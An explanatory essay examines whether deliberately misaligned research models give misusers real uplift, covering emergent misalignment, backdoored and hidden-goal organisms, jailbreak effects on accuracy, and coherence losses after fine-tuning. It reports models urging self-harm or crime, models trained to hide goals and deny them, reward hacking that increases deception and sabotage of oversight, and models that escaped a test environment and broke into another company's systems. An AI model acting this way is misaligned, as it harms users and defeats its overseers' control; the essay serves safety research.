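# Whether deliberately misaligned AI models give misusers real capability uplift

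## The misaligned model, the helpful-only model and the worry about misuse

A misaligned model is, roughly, one that does not try to do what its developers and users want. This is normally an accident, but to study a particular kind of misalignment, AI safety researchers deliberately train models to show it. They call these models "model organisms", a term from biology, where laboratories keep fruit flies and mice to learn about processes that are hard to observe elsewhere.

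Some of these organisms start out as very capable models, so a person with harmful aims might steal one, or download it if its makers publish it. It is not obvious whether it would be as useful to that person as a model that never refuses, or much less useful.

### Fine-tuning, refusals and safeguards

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge, which is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of the same weights on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

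Developers also fine-tune models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. This learned behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of chemistry and French. Companies add safeguards outside the weights, such as filters that screen questions and answers, but these work only while the company runs the model on its own machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), people who hold the weights can bypass built-in safeguards, and a developer generally cannot undo a release after discovering a risk.

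The public uses safety-trained models, which help with most requests and decline some. A helpful-only model complies with every request, including harmful ones, and its developers intend it to behave normally otherwise, though real ones fall short of this in some ways. Laboratories use such models for research. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had a helpful-only version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet write sample conversations, then used those conversations to train misaligned models.

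A helpful-only model will do dreadful things on request, but it can do so without being hostile. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o without refusal training. They gave it 44 prompts meant to draw out malice, such as asking what it would do as ruler of the world. It scored 7% on their measure of misalignment, all of it from a few narrow areas (it suggested suicide to a vulnerable user, for example), and it showed no general hostility. When the team fine-tuned the same model on bad advice, it became broadly malicious, to about the same degree as safety-trained GPT-4o fine-tuned the same way. Training can therefore make a model hostile whether or not it has learned to refuse.

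### Kinds of model organism

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) use the term "model organism" for any language model trained to have an undesired or unnatural behaviour, including harmless quirks. The misaligned organisms fall into roughly four overlapping kinds.

Some models misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes, and the resulting model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for the eradication of humanity in conversations unrelated to programming. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice proposed robbing a bank, starting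 a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen such datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they also made a control by fine-tuning a copy of the same model in the same way on harmless data. The controls showed almost no shift, which suggests that the bad content caused the shift, not fine-tuning itself.

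Another kind of model organism pursues a goal that researchers have trained into it. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, show up in many answers, while others, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, may appear only when the subject comes up. The team added thousands of ordinary conversations to the training data for some of the models so that they would behave normally on most inputs. It also trained the models not to confess when asked.

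Such models do not always behave as labelled. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests thirteen AuditBench organisms. Seven met the standard, which required a model to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an unmodified control model.

A third group misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular cue, called a trigger. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, made three medical examples, one of which leans towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. They tested each model on sets of case descriptions that differ only in whether the trigger is present, because a model that gives the biased answer for every patient has not learned the trigger.

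Some model organisms cheat by reward hacking, which means finding a way to earn the score in reinforcement learning without doing the work. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reward hacking on real coding tasks did not make a model broadly hostile, though it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. Domingues and colleagues, surveying earlier work, report that in other groups' experiments reward hacking did lead to emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly hostile.

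Researchers also sort organisms by purpose. In the discussion around *Three types of model organism*, one type is a worst case, meant to be as hard as possible for safety methods to handle, and another imitates a failure that might really happen. A commenter added models trained to have a dangerous ability, to find out whether it is possible, and a reply compared this to gain-of-function research in biology. Such a model would be a misuse risk by design. The harder case is an organism whose makers wanted only the bad behaviour, but which gets its abilities from the underlying model.

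### Why researchers build them, and what they said about the risk

In 2023 a team at Anthropic argued in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that this research was needed because nobody had clear examples of the failures that most concerned them. These were a model that performs well in training so that it can pursue another aim once deployed, and a model that behaves well when watched but cheats when it isn't. Without examples, the field was choosing its remedies on philosophical grounds.

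The team proposed to produce such failures piece by piece. In one experiment, the researchers would give the model a standing instruction to tell users that the AI hates them, and would label each conversation as training or deployment. They would then train the model to give helpful and harmless answers, switch the label to deployment, and see whether the hateful behaviour returned. Early versions would spell everything out for the model. Later versions would give it less and less help, and the more help it still needed, the further the failure would be from arising in ordinary training.

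Once researchers have produced a failure in a model, other people can test ways to detect and fix it. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes the same use for models with secret loyalties, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The Anthropic team also hoped that undeniable demonstrations would create the kind of scientific agreement that made the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer possible. They expected to learn something even if they failed to produce misalignment, since great difficulty in producing it on purpose would suggest that alignment is easier than they feared.

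They considered the objection that the research creates models more dangerous than any that would otherwise exist. They answered that the models of 2023 were too weak to do serious harm. Even the best of them failed a test of autonomous replication, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. The team planned only to fine-tune existing models and did not expect this to add much ability. They thought that, as long as nobody released the organisms publicly, the concrete danger was that the model might influence its researchers or break out of its data centre. Their argument implied that the work should start early, on the smallest models that can show the failure.

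The point about fine-tuning still looks right, because a model organism gets nearly all its ability from the model it started as, but the one about weak models no longer holds for frontier models. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, as Carter Musheno recounts in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

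Publishing these models has also become common. Sheshadri and colleagues released all 56 of theirs, although anyone could already download the originals. The 2023 team advised revisiting the objections after some progress. But their discussion of harm is about what the model itself might do, and the possibility that someone might steal the model and use it comes up only through the condition about public release.

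### The worry and the reply

The worry about misuse is that a laboratory that deliberately misaligns its best model might unintentionally produce a checkpoint close to a helpful-only model, with its abilities intact but its refusals gone. Refusing is a learned habit added to abilities the model gained in pretraining. Earlier experiments, summarised by Domingues and colleagues, showed that fine-tuning can weaken this habit even when the examples are few or harmless. Training a model to be malicious seems at least as likely to weaken it.

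The worry about misuse has some basis. Domingues and colleagues score eight behaviours, including dangerous content and assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For those prompts a refusal counts as aligned, so a model can score badly only by answering. But an answer can be harmful in intent and still be useless to the person who asked. The researchers also treat emergent misalignment as related to the weakening of refusals but distinct from it, so they track refusals separately. A high misalignment score alone does not establish that a model has become compliant.

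The reply is that a misaligned model makes a poor tool. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents the philosophical version of this argument for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that outdoes humans at virtually all intellectual work. An operator who wants to use such a system to seize power needs it to reliably pursue the operator's goals. If it has other goals, the operator cannot steer it and the plan fails. Deliberate misuse therefore seems to require an at least partly aligned system, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They add that the same tradeoff might exist for present-day systems, with less at stake.

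The qualifier "to some degree" matters because the reply is stronger for some kinds of misalignment than for others. A model with a secret loyalty to one country may well help a fraudster as readily as any other model would, because fraud has nothing to do with that loyalty. A model that waits for a trigger behaves like an ordinary model until the trigger appears, so it may also keep its ordinary refusals. The reply is much stronger for models that have learned to give bad advice, since there is no obvious reason they would give criminals better advice than they give everyone else. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained some of their models on subtly wrong answers, which had more technical detail and fewer conspicuous errors than the cartoonish ones. A novice who relied on such a model would have trouble noticing the mistakes.

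The training may also damage the model in ways unrelated to its aims. Wang, Bau and Wallace show that narrow training can harm a model's general ability and conversation quality, and that the harm varies considerably with the method. In the reinforcement learning experiments at OpenAI, models grew more misaligned as training went on, but later checkpoints also lost coherence, meaning their responses made less sense as answers to the prompt. The researchers had to stop at an earlier checkpoint to get a usable model.

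OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives a further hint. It found internal patterns of activity that were weaker in misaligned models than in controls, and several of these patterns related to answering questions and giving advice. That fits the idea that such a model has lost part of what made it an assistant. But this evidence is indirect, because a weaker pattern inside a model is not a measured drop in how much it helps anyone.

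### Misaligned and dangerous are different things

Musheno's CSIS guide distinguishes misaligned models from dangerous ones, and much of the confusion in this argument comes from assuming that the first are automatically the second. A model that obediently helps a malicious user is dangerous, but it is aligned in the sense that it does what its user wants. The helpful-only model is the clearest example. A small model that rants about exterminating humanity is misaligned but may be unable to do much about it. A system can also be both misaligned and dangerous, as in the Hugging Face incident, where capable models pursued something that nobody had intended.

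Musheno argues that a model's danger depends on who is using it. He pictures a ladder that each person or organisation has partly built out of money, skill, equipment and contacts, and asks which missing rungs the model supplies. A model can supply a rung and still leave its user unable to cause the harm. One study he cites found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work.

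Uplift usually means how much better a person does at a task with a given model than with the best alternative available to them. Misalignment scores and counts of missing refusals do not measure this. A misaligned checkpoint might answer every harmful request but give little uplift because its answers are wrong or off-task. It might also give nearly as much uplift as a helpful-only model if its misalignment concerns something the misuser does not care about.

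To measure the uplift from a misaligned model, we need to compare how much it helps a person carry out a harmful task with how much a helpful-only version of the same model does. Comparing it with the safety-trained original would be misleading, because almost any model that answers more harmful requests will seem more useful to misusers than the original. If we compared it with an unrelated model, differences in general ability would obscure the effect of the misalignment training.

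## How to measure a model's value to a misuser

For the most serious harms, a realistic trial comparing a misaligned model with its helpful-only version would itself be dangerous, so researchers mostly use substitutes, such as counting refusals or giving the model an exam. Each substitute measures only part of what makes a model useful, so it helps to separate those parts first.

### Three ways for an answer to fail

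Suppose a misuser sends a model a request. The model may refuse. If it answers, the answer may make no sense, and if it makes sense, it may still be wrong. The chance of a useful answer is therefore

P = C × K × A

where C is the share of requests that the model answers, K is the share of those answers that are coherent, and A is the share of the coherent answers that are correct. The formula doesn't assume that the three kinds of failure are unrelated, because each share counts only the answers that got past the previous hurdle.

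The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the formula works.

| Model | C | K | A | Useful answer in one try | In three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Misaligned | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.74 |

On one try, the helpful-only model is a little over twice as useful. Most of that gap comes from refusals. The difference in C alone would make the helpful-only model 1.6 times as useful, the difference in K about 1.2 times, and the difference in A only 1.05 times. The training hardly changed the accuracy of the model's coherent answers, though someone who saw only the 0.78 and the 0.36 might conclude that it had severely damaged the model's abilities.

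The last column gives the chance that at least one of three answers is useful, which is 1 − (1 − P)³. The misaligned model reaches 0.74, so asking repeatedly makes up for much of its unreliability. But this assumes that the tries are independent and that the user can recognise a good answer.

The tries are probably not independent. If the misaligned model always refused the same 40% of requests and always answered the rest, three tries would give only 0.56, because asking again would never turn a refusal into an answer. Evidence from other tasks suggests that a model's repeated attempts tend to have the same outcome. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. When an agent attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases,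 compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

### Why falsehood costs more than nonsense

The assumption that the user can recognise a good answer matters even more. Anyone can spot a refusal or gibberish within seconds and ask again, so a low C or K mostly just slows the user down. If the user keeps asking until a coherent answer arrives, the comparison depends only on A, which is 0.80 against 0.76 in the invented example. The two models are then almost equally good, at least for requests that the misaligned one will sometimes answer.

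A false answer is harder to reject, because the user must either already know the subject or test the answer, which may take weeks and use up materials.

Repeated sampling, in which a model answers the same question many times, helps more when the answers are easy to check. Researchers measure its results with pass@K, which *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines as the probability that at least one of K answers is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model solved 15.9% of real software problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. Programs are easy to check automatically, but in subjects without an automatic check, the usual methods of picking the best answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

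The gap between producing a correct answer and selecting it can be wide even with a few attempts. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised the chance that at least one was correct from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of a method for selecting an answer only rose from 37.9% to 38.0%.

A misuser will usually have some imperfect way of checking answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this limits accuracy however many times the user asks, because retrying replaces only the answers that fail the check, not the wrong ones that pass. Suppose a user accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. If 80% of a model's coherent answers are correct, then out of 100 the user accepts 80 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so 89% of the accepted answers are correct.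 For the misaligned model with an A of 0.76, the figure is 86%. For a model trained to give subtly bad advice, with an A of, say, 0.30, it is only 46%.

Stroebl and his coauthors collected solutions to programming problems that had passed a short set of tests, then ran them against a longer, hidden set. Weaker models' solutions failed the hidden tests more often. When the researchers also counted a penalty for each wrong solution that had passed the short set, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer. When the penalty was high enough, the best number for a weak model was zero, so the user would do better without it.

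These mistakes came from weak models that weren't trained to mislead. A model trained to mislead might make mistakes that are harder to notice, which would lower its ceiling further.

People are not always good at judging whether a model's answers are right either. In one experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants who saw an AI's answer without sources or an explanation agreed with 78.2% of the wrong answers and 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, and warn against generalising from the result. Still, a novice attempting something well beyond their knowledge is in much the same position.

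How much a model's false answers hinder a misuser depends on the crime. A criminal can easily test a phishing email or a piece of malware, while someone attempting a long laboratory procedure may not learn which step was wrong. Even a software test may miss a flaw, because code with security holes, like the code Betley's model learned to write, can run normally.

### Small losses over a long task

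Many harmful projects succeed only if a long series of steps all go right, so small differences in a model's reliability at each step become large differences in its chance of finishing. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.95 completes a ten-step task with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. At 0.90 per step, the probability is about 0.35. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has less than a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task.

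The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody corrects an error. If the user notices every failed step and gets one more try at it, the ten-step figures rise from 0.60 and 0.35 to 0.98 and 0.90. Whether the user can see a failure therefore matters even more in long tasks than in single answers, because a misuser who doesn't notice a failed step can't repair it and will build the later steps on it.

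Dependence between steps can raise or lower the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models become more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

Some evidence suggests that real tasks roughly follow the simple calculation. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that finishes half of its one-hour tasks should finish a quarter of its two-hour ones. Tasks it completes 80% of the time should also be about a third as long as those it completes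 half the time. METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close to that, with 15-minute tasks at 80% success and 59-minute tasks at 50%.

Ord has since changed his mind, and Zhao quotes him as concluding in 2026 that the chance of failure probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao argues that the curves can't show this. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail the hard ones early, so the failure rate for the whole set seems to fall even when it is constant within each task. On either view, a model that is slightly less reliable per step falls further behind as a misuser's task gets longer, though the views differ on how fast.

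### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak is a method of getting answers that a model has learned to refuse. Researchers used to judge jailbreaks mainly by how often they got the model to answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked how good the answers were. The same question applies to a model that has lost its refusals through misalignment training, so their method is useful here.

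Harmful questions are poorly suited to measuring a model's value to a misuser, because only an expert can tell a good bomb design from a bad one. Even an expert couldn't say whether the model would have produced a better design if it had never learned to refuse, because there is usually no such model to compare it with.

The researchers solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biology related to biosecurity, 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, and some harder mathematics. The original models answered these questions freely, so the researchers knew how accurate the models were before they were made to refuse. They made Llama models refuse either with a standing instruction or by fine-tuning them on examples of refusals. With the standing instruction, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused over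 99% of the mathematics problems.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing refusals. They rewrote the mathematics problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, keeping the numbers the same, and Claude refused about 93% of them. Since odd wording might cause errors even without a jailbreak, they also wrote versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept only the problems that Claude solved in that form.

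The team then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and measured three quantities:

- Success is the share of prompts to which the model gives any answer other than a refusal.
- Utility is the share of those answers that are correct.
- The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that has gone, or (original accuracy − utility) ÷ original accuracy.

The paper defines a successful jailbreak in two ways. One passage counts a jailbreak as successful only if the answer is correct, while the formula counts any answer that isn't a refusal. The formula must be the intended definition, because if only correct answers counted as successes, utility would always be 100% and there would never be a jailbreak tax.

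The tax varied widely between jailbreak methods. Countering the standing instruction did not reduce accuracy, and reversing the refusals by further fine-tuning reduced it only a little. Another method reduced accuracy on grade-school mathematics by up to 92% (the body of the paper gives 91%). The 70-billion-parameter Llama had solved 93.9% of those problems before the jailbreak, so a tax of that size would leave it solving about 8%. In one example from the paper, the jailbroken model worked through a problem about two smugglers' shipments in detail and arrived at 7 kilograms, but the correct answer was 20.

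How often a method got past refusals didn't predict how much accuracy the model lost, and some methods that succeeded about equally often had very different effects on accuracy. With Claude, methods that worked on more than 99% of the problems still reduced accuracy by up to 26%. The loss wasn't consistently greater on harder mathematics, and it wasn't smaller for larger Llama models. However, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found average losses of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and only 7.7% for the much stronger Opus 4.6.

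The results with no capability loss matter most for misaligned models. They show that a model that has learned to refuse still has its abilities, and that removing the refusals need not damage them. The large losses came from the particular method used.

Of the three factors, success corresponds to C, and utility combines K and A, because an incoherent answer to a mathematics problem counts as wrong. In the invented example, utility is 0.79 for the helpful-only model and 0.61 for the misaligned one, so the tax is 23%. That is much smaller than the gap between 0.78 and 0.36, because the tax leaves out refusals. The tax also compares a model's accuracy on the questions it answered with its original accuracy on all questions, which could mislead if a jailbreak works mainly on the easier ones.

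### What the usual tests leave out

Refusal benchmarks measure whether a model complies with a request, but they are often mistaken for a measure of its overall value to a misuser. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They also had people rate 1,361 responses from 0 to 1 for how fully each jailbreak had worked. Scoring the responses with a simple search for refusal phrases gave results that were on average 0.48 higher than the human ratings.

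The StrongREJECT grader gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer by averaging how specific and how convincing it is. On average, it came within about 0.01 of the human ratings. However, it doesn't score accuracy. The grading instructions, reprinted in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), tell the judge to comment on errors and to choose the higher score when in doubt. This is a serious weakness for testing misaligned models, because a detailed but subtly wrong answer could score close to 1.

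Multiple-choice tests have an answer key, so they come closest to measuring A. They show whether a model has kept its knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge in response to an open question. A model trained to give bad advice might do well on the test and still advise badly. Choosing among four options is also easier than writing a plan. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, the research institute Epoch AI considers two widely used biology tests much less informative about real risk than the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers the practical know-how that laboratory workers pick up on the job.

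Coherence scores are designed to measure K, not truth. In the benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, another language model rates each response from 0 (nonsense) to 100 (a clear answer), with 50 meaning partly meaningful but confused or rambling. Anything above 50 counts as coherent, so a fluent lie passes easily and a fairly muddled answer may pass too. The benchmark calculates misalignment rates from the coherent responses alone, so a model could produce nonsense half the time and still have the same misalignment rate as one that never does. The usual thresholds have another fault, since *Position* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless aesthetic preferences still gave "misaligned" answers 5.9% of the time.

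Agentic tests, in which a model carries out a whole task with tools, come closer to what a misuser wants. Unlike single questions, they capture compounding errors and the model's ability to recover from them. But Ord notes that METR's tasks all allowed automatic scoring, involved no other agents and put little limit on resources. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), adds that agents seemed to struggle in messier settings, where feedback was unclear or they had to seek out information. Such tests also cover only work done on a computer. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends studying the whole chain of steps to a biological attack, including the physical ones.

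Testing a model on its own doesn't measure how well a person can use it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models working alone often scored higher than novices working with models, so a model's test score can overstate what a novice would get from it. The score could also understate this, since a person can question a model for hours and compare its answers with those of other models.

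Trials with people are the only tests that measure uplift directly, and SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls them the strongest kind of evidence on biological risk. But they are slow and usually small. Two of the trials listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had eight and ten participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, warns that people in the group without AI may still encounter it through search engines or use it at home. When a task is very hard, as in the laboratory trial that Musheno cites, too few people in either group finish it for the trial to reveal much about the difference between them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own main result.

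## What misalignment training costs in coherence and ability

Fine-tuning on any data can damage a model. Learning new material sometimes erases old skills, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a model that has just trained on thousands of programs may answer an ordinary question in code. So if a misaligned model makes less sense than the original, the harmful content of its training data isn't necessarily the cause.

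A benign control helps separate the effect of fine-tuning itself from the effect of harmful data. Suppose a model has a coherence score of 99. It scores 95 after fine-tuning on harmless data, or 80 if the same fine-tuning uses harmful data instead. Fine-tuning itself lowered the score by 4 points, and the harmful content lowered it by another 15. A helpful-only model has also been fine-tuned, so it may well have lost the 4 points too. Only the other 15 would make the misaligned model a worse tool by comparison.

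### Eight models and thirteen harmful datasets

Domingues and colleagues took the broadest measurements of how misalignment training affects coherence and ability, using their EMERGE benchmark, described earlier. They fine-tuned eight models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, once on each of thirteen datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. The datasets include insecure code, wrong advice about cars, careers and law, wrong mathematics, and openly malicious answers.

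For each one, the team compared how often it showed eight kinds of bad behaviour with how often the original did. Some kinds were already common. When a prompt pressured the original Gemma-4-31B to deny something true, it gave a deceptive answer about 70% of the time, so it had little room to get worse. EMERGE therefore expresses each change as a share of the room that was left:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

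Gemma's rate of deception rose by about 12 percentage points out of a possible 30, a shift of roughly 0.4 on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model misbehaves every time.

The team measured ability separately, with multiple-choice science questions, grade-school mathematics, and instructions that a program can check. Coherence is the share of responses that the judges, two other language models, rated coherent. The table shows averages over the thirteen datasets. Changes in coherence, ability and refusals are in percentage points, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content.

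| Model | Average shift | Coherence | Ability | Refusals | CBRN shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 | −6.7 | −6.3 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 | −1.7 | −4.1 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 | +1.0 | −2.8 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 | +1.3 | +2.5 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 | −5.9 | +3.8 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 | +0.6 | −1.6 | 0.053 |
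| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 | +0.3 | +0.9 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

Misalignment training lowered coherence by 11 to 26.5 points in six of the eight models. Ability fell much less. Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B each lost more than 5 points, but the other six stayed within 1.7 points of their starting scores, and five of those six improved slightly. Qwen3-8B lost more coherence than any other model, while its ability rose by a point.

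In terms of the earlier formula, K fell and A barely changed. If nearly all of Qwen3-8B's answers made sense before, about 73% do now, so a user has to ask about 1.4 times on average to get a coherent answer. This is only a nuisance for a single question, but it matters much more in a ten-step task, where the chance that all ten answers make sense on the first try is only about 4%. Allowing one retry at each step would raise that chance to 47%, and allowing two would raise it to 82%, provided the tries are independent.

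The averages also hide differences between datasets. Training on bad legal advice lowered the models' scores on the science questions by 10.6 points but barely lowered their scores for following instructions. Training on wrong mathematics lowered the mathematics score by 22.6 points, but EMERGE leaves this figure out of its comparison because the data taught the models to give wrong answers in mathematics. Such a model might still be able to work out the right answers. The drop in science could have a similar explanation, because a model that has learned to give bad advice may pick a wrong answer when it knows the right one.

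CBRN content shifted the least of the eight behaviours, by an average of 0.04 across all the models. Flattery had the next smallest shift, at 0.13, and deception had the largest, at 0.43. Ministral was the only model in which CBRN content increased much, from about 8% of responses to about a quarter.

This is one of EMERGE's weaker measurements. EMERGE removed test questions on any subject in a model's training data, to avoid counting what the model had learned directly. Four of the thirteen datasets contained some science, so models trained on them had too few CBRN questions left to score. One of the four was the openly malicious dataset, so the CBRN average leaves out the training data readers would most want to know about. The judges also agreed poorly with a human rater on these responses, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

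### The model that hardly changed

None of the thirteen datasets changed Qwen3.8-27B much. Its overall rate of misbehaviour rose from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues don't think the training failed, because it converged normally and the changes to the model were active during the tests.

The team suggests that the model's design may be responsible. They trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones unchanged. In most language models, every layer has an attention mechanism, which carries information from one word to another, and the added weights can alter all of these mechanisms. Only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers have the usual kind of attention. The other 48 move information between words in a different way, which the added weights didn't alter. The team tested no other model with this design.

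Another check in the same paper makes the result look even less like resistance to misalignment. Two of the datasets train a behaviour that EMERGE measures directly, either making things up or flattering the user. Domingues and colleagues tested whether each model showed the trained behaviour on subjects missing from its training data. On making things up, Ministral shifted by 0.995 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.000. Qwen3.8-27B didn't shift on flattery either. The check is coarse, with only 23 questions for making things up, but Qwen3.8-27B apparently didn't extend even the behaviour it was trained on to new subjects. Its intact coherence and ability therefore don't show that a model can become misaligned without losing either. The same doubt applies in part to Gemma-4-31B, which barely shifted on this check, though it did become more deceptive.

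Domingues and colleagues regard lost coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning, not a sign of misalignment. They point out that Qwen3-8B lost the most coherence but shifted only moderately toward misalignment. Across all eight models, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.73 between lost coherence and misalignment, but most of that comes from the two models that hardly changed. Without them, the correlation is about 0.39, which could easily be chance with only six models.

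Models trained on harmful data lost 1.4 points of ability on average, while the benign controls gained 0.1. The paper attributes the loss of coherence to fine-tuning itself. The benign controls could show whether this is right, but the paper gives no coherence figures for them, so the explanation remains untested on these models.

### Intact knowledge, broken answers

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, do report coherence for benign controls. They compared four much larger or more advanced models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. They fine-tuned one copy of each on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used, and another on secure code.

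The knowledge test had 228 questions, four from each of 57 subjects, and each question was asked ten times. None of the four models trained on insecure code showed a statistically detectable loss. GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2.3 points lower than before the training, a difference that could be due to chance on a test of this size, and Qwen3.5 scored slightly higher. The test could easily have missed a loss of two or three points, but it would have detected a collapse in a model's knowledge.

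On open-ended questions, the same models did much worse. Costa and Vicente asked each model eight questions thirty times each, and GPT-4o scored the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1's average score fell from 99 to 80 after training on insecure code, and Qwen3.5's fell from 97 to 43. EMERGE reports the share of coherent answers instead, so the results aren't directly comparable. An average of 80 might mean that a fifth of the answers were nonsense or that all of them were a little muddled, which would be harder for a user to spot.

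The knowledge test required only a single letter, and every fine-tuned model gave a valid one every time. An open question also requires the model to stay coherent over a longer answer. A misuser who needs a written plan would notice the loss of coherence, but one who can break a problem into short, closed questions might hardly notice it.

Costa and Vicente were mainly interested in another kind of damage, which they call persona-model collapse. They think emergent misalignment wears down a model's ability to play different characters and keep them apart. To test this, they had each model play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and rate its agreement with 30 moral questions from 0 to 5. Each character answered each question ten times.

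The models trained on insecure code gave more extreme and less consistent answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of its answers before the training and 73% after it. After the training, its ten ratings differed by at least four points on 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question, which never happened with the original model. The trained model had not just stopped following instructions, since it got all 300 items right on a simple lookup task.

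### Harmless data does damage too

Training on secure code also made the models less coherent, and in some of them it accounted for most of the loss. The table gives the average coherence scores, including those for DeepSeek-V3.1, which Costa and Vicente left out of their main analysis because both kinds of training had disrupted it so badly.

| Model | Original | Secure code | Insecure code | Lost with secure code | Further loss with insecure code |
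|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 | 3.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.0 | 28.1 | 7.4 | 67.9 | 20.7 |

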